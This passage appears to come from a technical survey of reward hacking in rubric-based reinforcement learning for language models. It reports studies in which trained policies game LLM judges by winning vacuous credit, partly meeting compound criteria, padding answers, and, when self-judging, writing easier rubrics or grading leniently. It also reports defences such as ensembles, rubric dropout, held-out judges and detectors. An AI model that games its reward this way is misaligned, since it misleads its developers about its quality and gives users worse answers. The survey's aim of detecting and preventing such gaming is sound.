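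A developer can look for these incentives before training. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the weighted sum changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered the sum by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase did.

### Statistics from before training

Training also changes the policy's responses, and a developer may have computed the weights from responses collected before training. Suppose the verdicts on working code and on explanation correlate at 0.6 in those earlier responses. If the policy then learns to explain everything without getting better at coding, the correlation disappears.

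Whitened weights computed from the early responses would give each of these criteria 0.79 times the weight of an independent one. After training, the criteria are no longer correlated, but working code still gets the reduced weight.

The pass rates of criteria also change during training. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) calls criteria saturated once all responses meet them, and *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates the rubric along with the policy to avoid saturation.

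However, recomputing the weights during training can produce a worse policy. *Rubric Dropout* tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the current responses differ most. On medical prompts, the policy trained with POW3R scored 27.0% under a stronger judge than the one used in training, while a policy trained with the original weights scored 28.2%. This is possibly because verdicts vary most on criteria the policy is just learning to exploit.

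### The Autorubric training run

Rao and Callison-Burch used Autorubric scores to train Qwen3-4B on 80% of a set of 402 prompts and kept the rest for validation. Each prompt had about seven expert-written criteria, and Gemini-3-Flash judged the responses against them. The mean training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then declined in the last two. Scores rose most on criteria for style, phrasing and format, while some criteria on content and facts remained unmet.

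This order fits a policy that collects easy points first, but it isn't clear evidence of reward hacking. The prompts test whether a model follows detailed instructions, so a particular style or format may be what the user wanted. A falling training score doesn't suggest hacking either, since a policy that exploits its judge should keep scoring higher.

On 81 validation prompts, the best checkpoint scored 0.795, up from 0.756, and its responses were a third shorter. Rao and Callison-Burch chose that checkpoint using the same prompts, which probably inflates the gain. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini judge them, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

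### Wrong verdicts or a wrong rubric

When the score rises and quality doesn't, the verdicts may be wrong, or the rubric may reward the wrong things. Let *R* be the training score, *R*\* the score that correct verdicts would give under the same criteria and weights, and *Q* the response's real quality on the same scale. Then

$$R-Q=(R-R^*)+(R^*-Q)$$

The first bracket contains the errors in the verdicts, which a better judge can reduce. Even a perfect judge would not change the second, which contains missing criteria, bad weights, double counting and preferences that a sum can't represent.

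Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific prompts with rubrics from RubricHub, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the same responses on the same criteria. Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the policy had newly gained credit and counted that credit as wrong if all three models rejected it.

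| Judge in training | Wrong share of new credit, medicine | Wrong share of new credit, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Across all the runs, 36% of the wrong credits went to responses that met only part of a compound criterion, typically one of two things it required. In another 35%, the judge treated something absent or only implied as stated, and in 29% it accepted related but different content. GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Splitting compound criteria should prevent many errors of the first type, but it creates the double counting described earlier unless the weights are divided too.

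*Rubric Dropout* found a similar divergence with Qwen3-8B. On HealthBench-Hard, the score from Claude Sonnet 4.6 peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the score from GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, kept rising to 72%. Both judges used the same criteria, and a constant bias in either one couldn't make the scores move in opposite directions, so the growing gap suggests wrong verdicts.

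### Vacuous credit

Some wrong verdicts give credit for content the response doesn't contain. Fan and Yoon (2026) call this *vacuous credit* in *MetaRubric*. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. One criterion requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

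Fan and Yoon tested how much verdicts depend on the required content, using 1,000 responses that had received credit during training. GPT-5.5 made two edited versions of each, one that kept the generic statements but removed everything needed to meet the criterion, and one that did the reverse. The table shows how often a criterion that passed in the original still passed after the edit.

| Judge | Required content removed | Generic statements removed |
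|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

The judges did respond to the missing content, but usually not enough to change the verdict. The rates may be lower for ordinary responses, because the tested responses came from policies in training, which may already have learned to write what the judge accepts.

GRPO compares each response's score with the average for its group, so one such verdict can also reverse the update for other responses. Suppose a group contains Response A, which has working code and tests, and a second response, which has working code and a tidy layout but only says that testing is valuable. Their correct scores are 8 and 6, so A is above the average of 7. If the judge credits the second response with tests, its score rises to 9 and the average to 8.5. A is now below average, so the update makes A less likely and the second response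 more likely.

Fan and Yoon trained Qwen3-8B on HealthBench's physician-written criteria with each of the two judges. Both times the training reward rose while the score from a panel of three stronger judges declined. Expert-written criteria therefore don't prevent the problem.

### Correct verdicts, worse answers

Problems remained in the runs with GPT-OSS-120B, even though most verdicts were right. In medicine, the three stronger models preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's response on 78.4% when they judged without it. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered conciseness by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

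Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics have too many criteria for what to include and too few for what to avoid. Criteria that reward a response for containing something had 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that check truth or forbid something had 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of truth and prohibition criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

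*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the loss of appropriateness to summing the criteria, because grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of it. Both explanations can be true. A sum rewards each addition to an answer separately, and a rubric without a criterion against padding doesn't penalize the extra material. In one set of medical runs, training on the weighted sum cut appropriateness from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps.

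Overall judgments without a rubric aren't a reliable standard either, because they can depend heavily on which model is judging. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum in 90.3% of pairs, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 1.2%.

### Judge ensembles

If the verdicts are the problem, a developer can combine several judges. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (*Judging the Judges*, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the medical rubrics from *Rubrics as Rewards*, with implicit aggregation. They tested plain averages, averages weighted by each judge's confidence in its rating, and a rule that drops a response from the update if the judges' ratings differ too much.

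| Judges in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, disagreements ignored | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence, disagreements ignored | 0.364 |

Averaging alone did worse than the better judge of the pair, so the benefit came from leaving out disputed responses. That benefit was sensitive to the threshold for leaving them out. On a sample of 1,000 conversations, a threshold of 0.30 gave a score of 0.330, but 0.25 gave 0.301 and 0.35 gave 0.273. These swings suggest that chance played a part, and the researchers chose the threshold using the same benchmark on which they report results. On GPQA-Diamond, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge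 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

An ensemble can't catch mistakes that all its judges make, and language models have many mistakes in common. It also can't fix a bad rubric. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring disagreements may discard cases in which one judge correctly spots a danger that the other misses.

### Changing the criteria during training

*Rubric Dropout* randomly ignored about half of the criteria at each training step. Late in training, the stronger judge gave higher average scores than without dropout, 30.1% rather than 28.2% in medicine and 57.4% rather than 50.4% in science. The best scores at any point in training improved less, from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine and from 67.5% to 69.8% in science, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. It can't correct a wrong weight, because the criteria keep their relative influence over many random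 subsets.

In Fan and Yoon's method, the judge gives three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether there is evidence for it. Only the lowest score counts. After each stage of training, a model proposes clearer wording for the criteria based on the policy's responses. The program accepts a revision only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on other responses and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. The method also gives more weight to groups of criteria that the policy often fails, within limits that keep minor points from outweighing major ones.

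MetaRubric raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard to 13.0, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, reached 13.3 without any of MetaRubric's changes. Keeping the wording and weights fixed lowered MetaRubric's score by 3.2 points, and removing the evidence checks lowered it by 1.2. Each result comes from a single training run.

Fan and Yoon also trained a new policy using the final rubric from the start, and it scored only 9.0, barely above the untrained model's 8.8. The revised rubric seems to have suited one policy at one stage of training, rather than simply being a better description of a good answer. A developer who reuses the final rubric to train the next model may therefore lose most of the benefit of revising it.

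Before training starts, *RubricArmor* repairs faults that are already visible, and a developer can combine it with any of these methods.

### Held-out judges and human checks

A judge that takes no part in training can show when to stop training. In the medical run from *Rubric Dropout*, stopping when the stronger judge's score peaked would have given 31.2%, more than the dropout policy's average of 30.1% late in training. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so the paper used it only every 20 steps.

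Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no judge. They have the policy write responses when given the rubric, then measure how much less likely the same policy would be to write them without it. This gap narrows as the policy learns the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the gap stopped narrowing midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger panel's scores, while GPT-4o-mini's own scores gave no reason to stop.

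Both signals depend on the rubric, so they may not reveal its faults. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, both kept improving until almost the end of training, even though the stronger models judged the untrained policy to be better when they didn't use the rubric. A developer also needs to test the policy against criteria that training never used, or have people evaluate it.

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans, using rubrics that Llama-4-Maverick had extracted from published papers. Human experts in machine learning spent 225 hours comparing plans and preferred the trained model's for 70% of the research goals. The researchers had set a strict length limit after plans grew longer in early experiments. A rising rubric score can therefore reflect real improvement, at least when the rubrics come from outside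 the model being trained and plan length is limited.

Real training runs rarely show exactly when a model begins to exploit errors in the score. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore plant known biases in a judge. This lets them identify when the exploitation begins and test an automatic detector on the training logs.

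### One model in all three roles

If the policy also writes the rubric and gives the verdicts, it can raise its score by answering better, writing an easier rubric or judging more leniently. Whether training rewards easier rubrics depends on how the responses are grouped. If all the responses in a GRPO group share one rubric, an easy criterion that they all pass cancels out. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes a rubric and an answer in the same output, so each output can have its own rubric. Response A scores 0.67 under the merge-function rubric but 1 under a rubric that only asks for tests, so an update that compares these scores favours the easier rubric. *Think-with-Rubrics* acknowledges this risk and adds a second reward based on an outside rubric.

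*EvoLM* (2026) rewards the rubric writer for widening the gap between a small judge's scores for preferred and dispreferred responses, rather than for high scores. On one mathematics problem, the trained writer put 80% of the weight on a criterion that contained the expected answer. This makes the judge's task easier, but if the writer's answer is wrong, the rubric rewards responses with the same mistake.

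In *EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one policy writes both the answers and new criteria but judges neither. A frozen copy of the original model screens the criteria, and a separate frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, grades the answers. The reward also includes a fixed base rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no part in training, judged the final results. With Qwen3-8B, the average over five benchmarks was 56.3, compared with 52.9 for a fixed rubric written by the original model and 53.2 when a separate, untrained model updated the criteria. These results show that a policy can help write its own rubric, but they do not show that it can also safely act as the judge.

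*Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (2025) makes the policy its own judge and reports better results on difficult tasks, but only on HealthBench. Goel and colleagues used a frozen copy of the initial policy as the judge, so it couldn't change during training. Mahmoud and colleagues cite that work as a sign that gains on self-graded rubrics may not carry over to stronger judges. SIGMA, in which one model fills every role, improved on outside safety benchmarks, but its Model Spec supplied a standard that the model hadn't written.

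Shan and Shao warn that updating the rubric and the policy together can create feedback loops and make criteria drift. None of these studies compares one model in all three roles with the same set-up split among separate models, so the added risk of using one model is plausible but unmeasured. A developer can check for part of this risk by saving some responses from before training. Each later version of the model then writes new rubrics for the same prompts and regrades the saved responses. If the scores rise, the standard has become easier, because the responses haven't changed.
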